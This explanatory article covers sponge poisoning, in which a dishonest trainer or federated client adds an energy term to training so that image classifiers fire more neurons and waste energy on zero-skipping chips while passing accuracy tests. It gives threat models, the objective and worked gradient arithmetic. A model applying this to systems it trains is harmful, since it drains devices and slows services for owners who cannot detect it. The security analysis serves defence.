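# Sponge poisoning: training-time attacks that raise a neural network's inference energy and latency

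## Why a network's energy use depends on its activations

Sponge poisoning is an attack on a neural network's training that makes the finished model use more energy, and often more time, on every input. The model is about as accurate as a clean model, which has the same architecture and is trained on the same data without the attack. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues introduced the attack in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) for two situations. In the first, a company pays an outside party to train its model. In the second, many devices train one model jointly, which is called federated learning, and the attacker controls some of them. The owner of a poisoned model might notice only that batteries run down early or that answers come late.

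Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In a typical image classifier, nearly half of the numbers that go into the multiplications are zeros. An attacker can cancel this saving by turning those zeros into small non-zero numbers, while hardly changing the model's answers.

### Where the zeros come from

A neural network is made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. The weights stay the same once training ends, but the activations vary with the input to the network.

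In image networks the fixed function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which leaves a sum of 2.3 unchanged and turns a sum of −0.7 into 0. A neuron fires on an input if its activation is not zero. Activation sparsity is the share of activations that are exactly zero for a given input.

Many image networks also use max pooling, which shrinks a layer's output by keeping only the largest value in each small window. ReLU outputs no negative values, so pooling after it gives 0 only when every value in the window is 0. A window of (0, 0, 0, 3), for example, gives 3. Cinà and colleagues class both ReLU and max pooling as sources of sparsity, although pooling after ReLU creates no new zeros.

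In *Cnvlutin*, Albericio, Judd and colleagues (2016) ran six image classifiers on a thousand photographs and counted the zeros in the convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and do most of the arithmetic. On average, 44% of the activations entering multiplications were zero, ranging from 37% to 50% across the networks. They speculate that this is because neurons detect features such as lines and curves, and most features are absent from most places in most pictures.

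Different neurons were zero on different photographs, but the overall share of zeros barely changed. No neuron was zero on every input, and only 0.6% were zero on at least 99% of inputs, so a chip has to find the zeros while it runs. Because the share varied so little between photographs, altering the weights seems to be a more effective way to change it than altering the photograph.

This applies to ReLU networks. Large language models mostly use smoother functions such as GELU and Swish. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that these functions shrink small values without setting them to exactly zero. Models that use them therefore have few zero activations for an attack to remove.

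### Skipping a zero, step by step

Nearly all of a network's arithmetic consists of dot products, which multiply each activation by a weight and add the results. Here is a dot product with four terms, two of which have a zero activation.

| Position | Activation | Weight | Product | Zero-skipping chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | multiplies |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | omits |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | 0 | omits |
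| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | multiplies |

Suppose a layer multiplies the activations (1, 0, 0, 3) by the weights (2, 5, −4, 1) and adds the products. An ordinary chip performs four multiplications to get 5. A zero-skipping accelerator, a chip that omits multiplications in which one operand is zero, performs only two. In Cnvlutin, a zero-skipping design that Albericio and colleagues proposed, a small circuit drops the zeros when a layer writes out its activations. It stores each remaining value with its position, so (1, 0, 0, 3) becomes the pairs (1, position 0) and (3, position 3). The next layer uses each position to find the matching weight, multiplies the value by that weight, and adds the results. The sum is still 5, although the weights 5 and −4 were never multiplied.

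Replacing the two zeros with 0.01 changes the sum from 5 to 2 + 0.05 − 0.04 + 3 = 5.01, but the chip now has to carry out all four multiplications. This is why a model can use more energy and remain accurate, and a training objective can exploit this by making more neurons fire.

In the ideal case described in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), throughput rises by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) when a share ρ of the activations is zero. At 44%, that factor would be about 1.79. In simulation, Cnvlutin was 1.37 times as fast on average as an otherwise similar accelerator that multiplied everything, with speedups on individual networks ranging from 1.24 to 1.55. Part of the shortfall comes from the first layer, which Cnvlutin does not accelerate and which took 21% of the running time on average. The other layers also lose some speed because multipliers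 that finish their portion early sit idle until the others catch up.

Cinà and colleagues credit Cnvlutin with halving energy consumption, but Albericio and colleagues never report that. They report 7% lower power, a 1.47-times improvement in energy multiplied by running time, and a 2.01-times improvement in energy multiplied by running time squared. Dividing 1.47 by the speed-up of 1.37 implies an energy saving of about 7%. Treating the reported 7% as a cut in power and combining it with the shorter running time implies a saving of about 32%. These results are inconsistent with each other, but neither is close to half. The claim of halved energy may have come from the 2.01 figure.

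### Sparse hardware since Cnvlutin

Engineers are still building chips that skip zeros, but doing fewer multiplications does not guarantee less time. Saboo and Verma (2026) report in *SkipLane* that often 50 to 85% of values are zero after ReLU. When they modified a working accelerator on a small programmable chip to skip zeros, it became slower. An image with half of its input zero took 2.7 times as long as one with no zeros, because the partial results now arrived at scattered times and the chip spent its time merging them in memory. Their redesign fixed most of this, but on a small digit-recognition network, one layer ran 1.26 times as fast as on the ordinary engine while another ran at only 0.87 times its speed.

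Chips that exploit zeros wherever they fall need complex circuitry and a lot of silicon area, according to *Efficient Reconfigurable Architectures for Deep Learning* (2026), and the field has turned to structured sparsity, in which the zeros must follow a fixed pattern. The zeros that ReLU produces do not follow one. Nvidia's A100 processor supports a pattern in which at most two of every four consecutive values are non-zero. *How to keep pushing ML accelerator performance?* (2025) describes this 2:4 pattern as the only one that production accelerators support natively.

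*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) notes that graphics processors (GPUs) typically cannot exploit activation sparsity. Loihi 2 can, because its circuits respond only to non-zero signals. The natural target of sponge poisoning is therefore a fairly specialised class of hardware. The mechanism described here gives no reason to expect much effect on processors that do not skip operations on zeros, so measurements on phones and other ordinary processors matter a good deal.

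### Energy first, latency second

A neuron that fires uses energy for arithmetic and for memory traffic, and the memory traffic can use far more. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) simulates a zero-skipping chip, assuming that a multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and that fetching one 32-bit value from external memory uses 1,950 picojoules, more than 500 times as much. A zero activation can save both kinds of energy, because the chip need not multiply by the corresponding weights and, in a suitable design, need not fetch them either.

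The total energy for an input is power multiplied by time:

E = (P_static + αCV²f) × t

P_static is the power the chip draws regardless of what it is doing. The other term is the switching power, where α is the share of the circuit that is active, C is its capacitance, V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. The running time is t. When more neurons fire, α rises immediately, but whether t rises depends on the chip. Eyeriss, another accelerator from the same period, switches its multiplier off when it meets a zero but, as Albericio and colleagues explain, does not move on to the next value any sooner. Having fewer zeros therefore raises energy use but not running time on such a chip, while it raises both on a chip like Cnvlutin, which does move on sooner.

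Heat can also cause delay. Extra power raises a chip's temperature, and past a certain limit the chip slows itself down (thermal throttling). Power then falls, but the job takes longer, and Shumailov and colleagues measured a net rise in energy. Their graphics card began to throttle at 84 °C, a temperature that some of their inputs exceeded. Across their tests, the factor by which energy rose was 1.15 to 1.62 times the factor by which time rose. These measurements come from language models, where the extra work had a different cause, so they are better evidence for the general order (energy first, then time) than for what happens to an image classifier with fewer zero activations.

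### Sponge examples

The inputs in those tests were sponge examples, which an attacker crafts to make a model use more energy or time than it normally would, without changing the model itself. Shumailov and colleagues searched for them in two ways. With access to the model's weights, an attacker can use calculus to find inputs that increase the activations in every layer. Otherwise, the attacker can use a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random inputs, measures how much energy or time each one takes, keeps the highest tenth, and recombines and mutates them to form the next pool. The researchers' main language experiments ran this for 1,000 rounds on a pool of 1,000 inputs.

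In language models, energy use and delay rose by as much as 30 times. A 50-character text sent to Microsoft's commercial translation service raised its response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Odd strings of characters split into more pieces than ordinary words and lead the model to produce much longer outputs. Both add computation, so these increases did not depend on activation sparsity.

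Image classifiers usually take pictures of a fixed size, so attacks must target sparsity, and these raised energy use by 1 to 3%. On ResNet-18, a common small image network, the best attack raised the share of neurons active after ReLU from about 60% to 69%, but simulated energy rose only from 51.7 to 53.4 millijoules per image. This is roughly what one would expect if sparsity depends more on the network than on the picture.

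According to Cinà and colleagues, an attacker who relies on sponge examples must run a separate, computationally intensive optimisation for each input and keep sending inputs to sustain the slowdown. Reusing a few inputs is risky because a service that stores past queries can detect near-copies and block the sender.

Later work has weakened the first of these objections. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) studied how flat, uniform surfaces in an image affect the share of neurons that fire, and derived simpler attacks that have a similar effect with a fraction of the computation. The second objection still holds, because the damage stops when the malicious inputs stop. A poisoned model uses extra energy even on its owner's ordinary inputs, because the attack is built into its weights.

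### Training, and tampering with it

Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. For a small batch of examples the computer works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

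If a weight is 0.5, its gradient is 2 and the step size is 0.1, one gradient update changes the weight to 0.3. Training repeats this process many times. The updates reduce whatever quantity is used as the loss, so whoever computes them can add a goal of their own to it.

Poisoning interferes with training, through the data or the updates, whereas a test-time attack manipulates the inputs and leaves the model unchanged. Security researchers also classify attacks by what they damage. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers, for example through a backdoor that causes an error only when a certain mark appears in the image. An attack on availability prevents people from using the system when they need it. Poisoning attacks on availability traditionally ruined the model's accuracy, which any test on fresh data would reveal. Sponge poisoning also targets availability, but it does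 so by raising energy use and latency, so checking accuracy alone will not detect it.

Training-time attacks are still a minority in research on energy-latency attacks. *Energy-Latency Attacks*, a 2025 survey by Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, lists six works that act during training and 19 that act on a model's inputs.

Federated learning spreads the training over many participants, or clients, who keep their data to themselves. The usual method is federated averaging, and Katevas, Perino and Kourtellis (2022), in *FLaaS*, ran it on the phones of more than 140 people for over a month. One round goes like this:

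1. The server sends the current global model to the available clients.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, which usually takes many gradient updates.
3. Each client returns its new weights.
4. Once enough clients have replied, the server averages the weights, and the result is the global model for the next round.

The averaging in the last step is an aggregation rule, the formula a server uses to combine what the clients send. Suppose ten clients count equally, and nine return 0.30 for some weight while one returns 0.50. The new value is 0.32, so the one client has shifted the result by a tenth of the difference between its value and the others'. All the clients start the next round of training from 0.32.

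"Update" can mean a single gradient step on one batch or everything a client sends back after a round of local training. Controlling a few gradient steps is different from controlling a few client updates, because only the client updates must still have an effect after being averaged with those of honest clients.

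## What the attacker controls: the threat models

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do and what the victim does to stop them. The kinds of attacker mentioned in work on sponge poisoning differ greatly in power. A company that trains the whole model can do almost anything to it, while someone who can only add a few photographs to the training data may be unable to mount the attack. Comparing these attackers requires knowing what each one sees, what they can change and for how long, what the victim checks, and what counts as success.

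### Paying someone else to train the model

Cinà and colleagues mainly consider outsourced training, which owners choose because training a large model takes hardware that many of them cannot afford. The sequence is:

1. The owner sends the trainer the training data, a minimum accuracy and possibly a description of the model, such as its architecture and when training should stop.
2. The trainer trains the model. A dishonest trainer tampers with it at this point.
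3. The trainer returns the weights.
4. The owner measures the model's accuracy on held-out data, which the trainer has never seen.
5. If the accuracy is high enough, the owner deploys the model on a zero-skipping accelerator, and the extra energy use begins.

*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* (2023) describes nearly the same sequence for phones. Clients pay a provider to use its servers, check the accuracy of the model they get back, and distribute it to their users. The attacker cannot access the model after that, so the whole attack has to be in the weights at delivery.

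The fourth step is an acceptance test, meaning the checks an owner runs on a delivered model before deploying it. Accuracy is the fraction of held-out inputs for which the model's highest-scoring class is correct, so it depends only on the final scores. Suppose a clean model gives a photograph of a cat the scores 5.00 for cat, 2.10 for dog and 0.30 for bird, and a poisoned model gives it 5.01, 2.08 and 0.33. Both models answer "cat", and the test counts both as correct, although the clean model may have had 45% of its activations at zero and the poisoned one only 5%. A larger or more secret test set would measure accuracy more precisely, but it still would not measure how many activations are zero.

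The owner also has no clean model for comparison, only an accuracy requirement. In several of Cinà and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned model was slightly more accurate than the clean one. An owner could also set an energy limit, but it is hard to know in advance what limit would be reasonable.

Cinà, in *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, his doctoral thesis, points out that the fourth step would stop the older availability attacks, which ruin accuracy.

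### Data, loss, updates and weights

An attacker might control the data, the loss, the updates or the weights. An attacker who controls the data chooses the training images, and perhaps their labels, but the victim's program still computes the gradient. Controlling the loss means choosing what that program minimizes. Controlling the updates means changing each weight by any amount, regardless of the gradient. An attacker who controls the weights can skip training and write in new values directly. *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) takes roughly this approach.

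To run the published sponge poisoning algorithm, an attacker must control the loss or something more powerful. The algorithm's energy objective, E, rises with the number of firing neurons. The attacker multiplies E by an attack weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the ordinary loss. In the earlier example, the loss gradient was 2 and the step size was 0.1, so ordinary training moved a weight from 0.5 to 0.3. If the gradient of E is 3 and λ is 1, the combined gradient is 2 − 3 = −1, and the weight moves to 0.6 instead.

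Cinà and colleagues call the samples on which they apply E the poisoning set, but these are ordinary training images with their ordinary labels, so inspecting them would reveal nothing wrong. The word "poisoning" is a little misleading because it suggests bad data.

The table sets out the five kinds of attacker.

| Attacker | Sees | Can change | For how long | What the victim checks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
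| Outside trainer | Data, architecture, required accuracy, all weights | Data, loss, updates and weights | The whole of training | Accuracy of the delivered model | The model passes and costs more to run |
| Interceptor | Whatever passes through the point of interception | The data, the training or the returned weights, depending on that point | While the interception lasts | Accuracy of the delivered model | As above, with an honest trainer |
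| Participant with a share p of updates | Its own samples and the current weights | The loss on its share | Its own turns | Accuracy of the finished model | The effect survives everyone else's updates |
| Federated client | Its own data and each global model it receives | The update it returns | Rounds in which it takes part | Possibly the updates, and the global model's accuracy | The effect survives averaging and later rounds |
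| Data contributor | Its own samples, perhaps little else | Samples and perhaps labels | Usually only before training | Possibly the data, and the model's accuracy | Ordinary training on the data produces a costly model |

Success is a matter of degree in all five. In Cinà and colleagues' formulation, the attacker seeks a model that uses as much energy as possible while staying as accurate as possible. They set no threshold for how much extra energy counts as success. The amount matters a lot to a victim, since many systems can absorb 10% more energy use without anyone noticing.

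### Trainers and interceptors

The outside trainer is the most powerful of the five attackers. It has the owner's data and chooses the training program, and the owner never learns what data it used. The trainer lacks only the held-out data, which matters little because the attack does not try to fake accuracy.

A trainer's motive is less clear. Cinà suggests that an attacker might target a competitor's models. An established cloud provider would risk losing customers for no obvious gain, so a rogue employee or an intruder on its machines seems more plausible to me than the provider itself.

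Cinà and colleagues mention the interceptor, or man in the middle, only in passing, as an alternative to a dishonest trainer. This attacker's powers depend on where the interception happens. An interceptor who alters the data on its way to an honest trainer is no more powerful than a data contributor, because the trainer still uses the ordinary loss. One who intercepts the finished weights on their way back can edit them or substitute a different model. One who breaks into the trainer's computers has all the trainer's powers. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, the interceptor tampers with the training examples, which on its own would not be enough to run Cinà and colleagues' algorithm.

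If the trainer digitally signs the model file, the owner can detect a substitution in transit, but a signature doesn't help against a dishonest trainer, who would sign the poisoned model.

### What the 5% limit is for

In their main experiments, Cinà and colleagues apply the energy objective to 5% or 15% of the training samples (the poisoned share, p). In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, they call control of only a few updates "a likely scenario" and give outsourced and federated training as examples. This is odd for outsourced training, because a trainer who runs the whole job can apply the objective to every sample.

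The 5% limit makes more sense as a handicap on the attacker. A trainer with full control could always choose to poison only 5% of the samples, so the experiments give a lower bound on what such a trainer can achieve. Poisoning a small share also saves some computation. As Cinà and colleagues write the algorithm, each poisoned sample needs a second pass through the network to compute the gradient of E, so poisoning 5% of the samples adds about 5% to the number of passes, and poisoning all of them doubles it.

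The other purpose is to represent an attacker who really is limited, which makes the exact definition of p important. Cinà and colleagues describe p as both a percentage of the training samples and a percentage of the gradient updates. These are the same if the weights are updated after every sample, as in their pseudocode, but their experiments use batches of 512. If the poisoned 5% of samples were scattered at random, an average batch would contain about 26 of them, and the attack would slightly affect practically every update. The attacker would control only a few updates if they instead poisoned 5% of the batches, leaving the other 95% clean.

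Distributed training in a data centre is a realistic case that fits the first arrangement well. Suppose twenty machines each compute the gradient on a twentieth of every batch, and a server averages the twenty gradients before each step. If an intruder controls one machine and adds the energy objective there, the intruder influences every update, and the average is the gradient of Cinà and colleagues' objective with p at 5%.

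Limited attackers also have more difficulty tuning the attack. Cinà and colleagues tried many values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, along with another setting of the attack, and reported results for the best combinations. They needed only 100 validation images to compare the resulting models, but they had to train those models first. A trainer can repeat the training as often as its resources allow. A participant with 5% of the updates gets one run, controlled by somebody else, and would have to guess the settings or carry them over from a model of its own. Success at 5% with well-chosen settings is therefore weaker evidence of what this participant could achieve than of what the trainer could.

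### Federated clients

A federated client has complete control over a small part of the process. It trains on its own device, so it can use any loss it likes, or even return numbers that no training produced. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) studies a single malicious client acting alone, which is about the weakest version of this attacker. A stronger version controls many clients at once.

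The client cannot choose when it takes part. In the procedure described in *Supplementary Material for Sibai* (2025), the server picks a subset of the available clients in each round. If it picks 10 out of 100 at random, a given client participates in about one round in ten, and honest clients may undo some of its work in between. A client can clearly compute a poisoned update, but this doesn't show that the effect of sponge poisoning survives federated averaging.

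The client also has an advantage over time because it receives a fresh copy of the global model whenever the server selects it. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) contrasts an attacker who poisons a fixed dataset with one who poisons a live stream. The first must finish before training starts and cannot know the order in which the samples will be used, whereas the second can fit each batch to the model's current state. In simulated online and federated learning, accuracy stayed intact through a preparatory phase, then dropped sharply after a single update on a poisoned batch. Because the attack damaged accuracy, the experiment is evidence that preparation helps an attacker, but not direct evidence about sponge poisoning.

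An owner who outsources training sees only the finished model, while a federated server handles every update and can intervene in each round. According to a textbook from eCampusOntario, the server can replace the average with a more robust estimate of the centre, limit the size of each update and add random noise, or run an extra validation phase that uses earlier global models. Validation that measures only accuracy will miss sponge poisoning for the same reason that the owner's acceptance test does. Limiting update size is more promising because it restricts how far any client can move the weights, whatever its goal.

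### Attackers who can only add data

Many owners train their own models on data collected from outside sources. Cinà distinguishes two such settings: training from scratch, and fine-tuning, where the owner adapts a model that someone else trained. In both, an attacker might be able to contribute images without access to the training program.

An attacker who can only supply training images cannot run the published algorithm, because the step that subtracts λ times the gradient of E is part of the training program and no image can insert it. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest future research on attackers who have access to a few training samples but cannot tamper with the learning algorithm. Their results are therefore not evidence that images scraped from the internet pose this risk.

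A different algorithm might still do it. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compares attackers who can submit arbitrary gradients with attackers who can submit only data. Earlier work had proved the two equivalent for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Bouaziz and colleagues report that poisoned data can also reproduce gradient attacks on neural networks, which are not convex, at least when the aim is to damage availability. For sponge poisoning, the attacker would need pictures on which the ordinary loss pushes the weights toward making more neurons fire. The result makes it more plausible that such pictures exist, but does not show that they do.

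Brachemi Meftah and colleagues describe an attack that alters part of the training data to make the relevant features harder to learn, which increases the computation needed for training. Sponge poisoning instead raises the energy and latency of inference, once the model is trained.

### Careless trainers

A trainer can also deliver an inefficient model unintentionally. If the owner doesn't specify the architecture, the trainer might replace ReLU with a smoother function such as GELU to try to improve accuracy, which would leave the model with hardly any zero activations. The owner would see the same symptom as in an attack.

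Energy use varies a good deal even between clean models of the same design. Cinà and colleagues report an energy ratio, which is simulated energy with zero-skipping divided by simulated energy without it. For clean versions of VGG16, a large image network, the ratio was 0.627 when trained on faces and 0.708 when trained on traffic signs. The second figure is 13% higher, while the mildest poisoning in their main results raised energy use by about 12%. An owner therefore can't conclude that a model was poisoned just because it uses somewhat more energy than expected.

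The definition of the attack should include intent, because otherwise every badly optimised model would count as poisoned. Intent matters much less for defence, since an owner who measures energy and rejects models that use too much is protected against both malice and carelessness. To tell the two apart, the owner would need evidence about how the model was trained. Sun and Zhang propose Proof of Training, a protocol that uses cryptography to let a developer prove that it used legitimate data and algorithms without revealing the weights or the dataset. An honest but careless trainer could in principle pass such a check, while one who had secretly changed the loss should fail it.

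### Drained batteries, missed deadlines and overloaded servers

Cinà and colleagues claim the attack would cause three kinds of harm. Batteries would run down sooner in devices such as wearable health monitors. Systems that have to answer quickly, such as automatic trading and self-driving cars, would become unusable. An attacker could also overwhelm web services with fewer queries.

They measure accuracy and simulated energy on image classifiers, and infer the three harms from those measurements. Each harm depends on something about the victim's system that the simulator doesn't model.

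The effect on battery life depends on the model's share of the device's total energy use. If the model accounts for 20% and poisoning raises its energy use by half, the device uses 10% more energy, and a ten-hour battery lasts a little over nine hours. A device that uses most of its energy running the model would lose far more battery life. The battery claim is the best supported of the three because it follows from extra energy use alone, provided the real chip behaves like the simulated one. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues note that later researchers implemented the attack on mobile devices.

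An attack can cause missed deadlines only if it increases running time, and on some chips zeros save energy but not time. Even when running time rises, the harm depends on how much slack the system has. A system that takes 20 milliseconds per input and has a limit of 25 can tolerate a 20% slowdown, but a 30% slowdown makes it late on every input.

The denial-of-service claim also depends on extra time, and even a modest slowdown could make a server much easier to overload. Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 700 from legitimate users, so an attacker needs to send 300 more to fill it. If each request takes 1.25 times as long, capacity falls to 800 and the attacker needs only 100, though users might barely have noticed the slowdown before the server filled up.

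## The training objective that makes more neurons fire

To train a costly model, an attacker has to turn "more neurons fire" into a number that gradient updates can raise. For Cinà and colleagues, that number is the energy objective E. Written out in full, their objective is to find the weights w that make this quantity as small as possible:

Σ L(x, y, w) over all samples in D − λ × Σ E(x, w) over the samples in P

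D is the whole training set, P is the poisoned subset (a share p of the samples) and λ is the attack weight. L is the ordinary loss on an image x with the correct label y, in this case cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 0.69 when it is 50%.

Training can reduce the expression by lowering L, raising E, or both. L covers every image, including those in P, so the model keeps learning to classify all of them. Cinà's thesis defines D as only the images outside P, but its algorithm still applies L to every image. With p at 5%, excluding P from L would make little difference.

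E is a count, and it can be much larger than L. A typical convolutional layer with 64 filters produces 65,536 activations from an image 32 pixels square, so one layer could add tens of thousands to E while L stays near 1. Cinà and colleagues therefore divide E by the number of parameters in the model, reasoning that E grows in proportion to it. The proportion isn't exact, because a larger image produces more activations without adding parameters to a convolutional layer. If the same layer takes 64 channels as input and uses 3 × 3 filters, it has 36,864 weights, and an image 64 pixels square raises its activations fourfold to 262,144 without changing that number. The same λ can therefore have a stronger effect on one model or dataset than on another, and comparing λ values across experiments means little.

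### The algorithm

The program starts from random weights, as in ordinary training, and works through the training set N times. For each image it computes the gradient of L. If the image is outside P, it takes a clean step:

w ← w − α∇L

Here α is the step size and ∇L is the gradient of L. If the image is in P, the program also computes the gradient of E and takes a sponge step:

w ← w − α(∇L − λ∇E)

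The two minus signs in front of ∇E cancel, so this step moves the weights toward a higher E.

The experiments used 100 passes through the data. CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so at p = 5% the poisoned subset contains 2,500. Counting repeats, the sponge steps therefore process 250,000 of the 5 million images used in training. These steps are spread throughout training, so the clean steps never have long to undo their effect.

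Cinà and colleagues calculate that sponge training takes time of order N × s × d × m, where s is the number of samples, d the input size and m the number of weights. Ordinary training is of the same order, because this kind of estimate ignores constant factors such as the second pass for each poisoned sample. At p = 5%, an owner who knew roughly how long training should take would be unlikely to notice the extra passes.

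### Counting neurons with a smooth function

Gradients can't be used to increase the exact number of non-zero activations (the ℓ0 norm), which would otherwise be the obvious choice for E. If an activation goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the count stays the same, so the gradient is zero. When an activation leaves zero, the count jumps, so there is no gradient at that point. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) faces the same problem when pushing a search model's parameters toward zero, and also uses a smooth substitute.

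Cinà and colleagues add that optimising the ℓ0 norm is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. But the result they cite is about finding solutions with as few non-zero entries as possible, and the attacker wants as many as possible, so the real problem here is the missing gradient.

Their substitute gives each activation a a score between 0 and 1:

a² / (a² + σ)

The smoothing constant σ is a small positive number. A neuron with zero activation scores 0, one with an activation of √σ scores one half, and one with an activation much larger than √σ scores nearly 1. E is the sum of these scores over all neurons in all layers.

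Take four neurons with activations 0, 0.01, 0.5 and 2, and let σ be 0.0001, one of the values that Cinà and colleagues chose.

| Activation | Exact count | Smooth count | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.9996 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.99998 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 2.50 | 4.25 |

Three neurons fire, and the smooth count is about 2.50. Doubling the largest activation from 2 to 4 raises the smooth count by only 0.00002, but it raises the sum of squares from 4.25 to 16.25. The chip's work doesn't change, because multiplying by 4 takes as much work as multiplying by 2.

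### Why the size of activations is the wrong target

According to Cinà and colleagues, an earlier attack by Shumailov and colleagues crafted sponge examples by increasing the ℓ2 norm of the activations, which is the square root of the sum of squares. Cinà and colleagues object to using this norm during training for two reasons.

The ℓ2 norm measures how strongly neurons fire, not how many do. In the example, the easiest way to raise the norm is to enlarge the 2, which doesn't increase the victim's energy use.

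The other is that it works against weight decay, a standard technique in which every update also shrinks each weight by a small fraction. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, gives the rule as

new weight = (1 − decay factor) × old weight − step size × gradient

With a decay factor of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.495 before the gradient changes it. Shrinking the weights discourages overfitting, in which a model fits its training images closely but does badly on new ones. Large activations generally need large weights, so a term that enlarges activations opposes the decay.

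Counting the neurons that fire avoids this conflict. *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) points out that the ℓ0 norm does not shrink values, because it depends only on whether they are zero. The same reasoning applies when an attacker raises the count instead of lowering it. Halving every weight and constant in a ReLU layer halves its activations, but the same neurons fire. The smooth count does depend somewhat on size. Halving the four activations in the example lowers the smooth count from 2.50 to 2.20, while the sum of squares falls by three quarters. Almost all of the drop in the smooth count comes from the weakest neuron.

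Cinà and colleagues tested the ℓ2 norm in place of E in the same algorithm. They trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and celebrity faces (CelebA), with p at 5% and 15%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with p at 5%, the energy ratio fell from 0.749 in the clean model to 0.737 in the poisoned one. Nine of the 12 poisoned models used less energy than their clean counterparts, and the other three used at most 0.9% more.

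The attack did much worse on the face images. At p = 5%, VGG16's accuracy fell from 0.771 to 0.189, and its energy use fell by a quarter when the attack was meant to raise it. Any acceptance test would reject a model that inaccurate.

Cinà and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to overfitting, but a breakdown in training seems at least as likely. The face task has eight classes, so an accuracy of 0.189 is not far above the 0.125 expected from random guessing. On the same faces, ResNet-18 fell to 0.478 at p = 5% but reached 0.761 at p = 15%, almost the same as the clean model, which is odd if the ℓ2 term causes steady overfitting. Accuracy on the training images would help show which explanation is right, since an overfitted model does well on those.

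The ℓ2 norm is also likely to cause trouble because it has no upper limit. Training can keep lowering the combined objective by making activations larger, however bad the predictions become. The smooth count cannot exceed the number of neurons, so once nearly all of them fire, E can barely increase and the weight updates again depend mainly on L.

This was less of a problem for Shumailov and colleagues because they changed only the input. With fixed weights and a limited range of pixel values, activations cannot grow indefinitely. Their best attack on ResNet-18 only moderately increased the number of neurons that fired.

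### Where the smooth count pushes

The slope of the smooth count is how fast an activation's score rises as the activation itself rises. The quotient rule gives

[2a(a² + σ) − a² × 2a] / (a² + σ)² = 2aσ / (a² + σ)²

The slope is zero at a = 0, rises steeply to a peak, and then falls. Setting the score's second derivative to zero gives a² + σ = 4a², so the peak is at a = √(σ/3), where the neuron's score is one quarter.

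With σ at 0.0001, the slope peaks at an activation of about 0.006. In the example, the slope is 50 for the activation of 0.01, 0.0016 for 0.5 and 0.000025 for 2. The energy term therefore acts almost entirely on neurons that barely fire. This helps the model stay accurate, because strong activations usually matter more to its answer. The slope of the square, 2a, instead grows with the activation, from 0.02 for the activation of 0.01 to 4 for the activation of 2.

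The zero slope at a = 0 looks like a serious flaw, because silent neurons are the ones the attacker most wants to change. ReLU makes this worse, because a neuron whose sum on an image rises from −0.02 to −0.01 still outputs 0. A small change to its weights therefore has no effect on E for that image, so the energy term contributes no gradient to a neuron's own weights on images where the neuron is silent.

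The attack gets around this because a neuron uses the same weights on every image. Suppose its sum is 0.01 on photograph A and −0.02 on photograph B. It fires weakly on A, where the slope is 50, so a sponge step on A raises the neuron's weights and constant. If the constant rises by 0.03, the sum becomes 0.04 on A and 0.01 on B. The neuron now fires on both, although B didn't contribute to the change. The slope on B is now 50 as well, so a sponge step on B can raise the sum further, which may make the neuron fire on a photograph C where the sum was even lower.

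A convolutional layer applies the same filter at up to 1,024 positions in a 32-by-32-pixel image. Where the filter gives a weak positive response, the energy term can raise the constant added to its output, which also raises its response at every other position in that image.

This mechanism could not activate a neuron that never fired on any image, unless changes in earlier layers happened to make it fire. Albericio and colleagues found no such neurons.

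This also explains how sponge steps on a small share of the images can raise energy use on all of them. A neuron's constant is the same for every image, so a sponge step that raises it while training on one image raises it for the rest too.

### Choosing σ

A smaller σ makes the smooth count more accurate but narrows the range of activations that the energy term can act on. A neuron's score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as its activation goes from √σ/3 to 3√σ. For σ = 0.0001, that is from about 0.003 to 0.03. The next table applies three values of σ to the same four neurons. The largest and smallest values are the ends of the range Cinà and colleagues tried.

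| σ | Smooth count (exact count is 3) | Slope at a = 0.01 | Activation with the steepest slope | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
| 0.0001 | 2.50 | 50 | 0.006 | 65 |
| 0.0000000001 | 3.00 | 0.0002 | 0.000006 | 65,000 |

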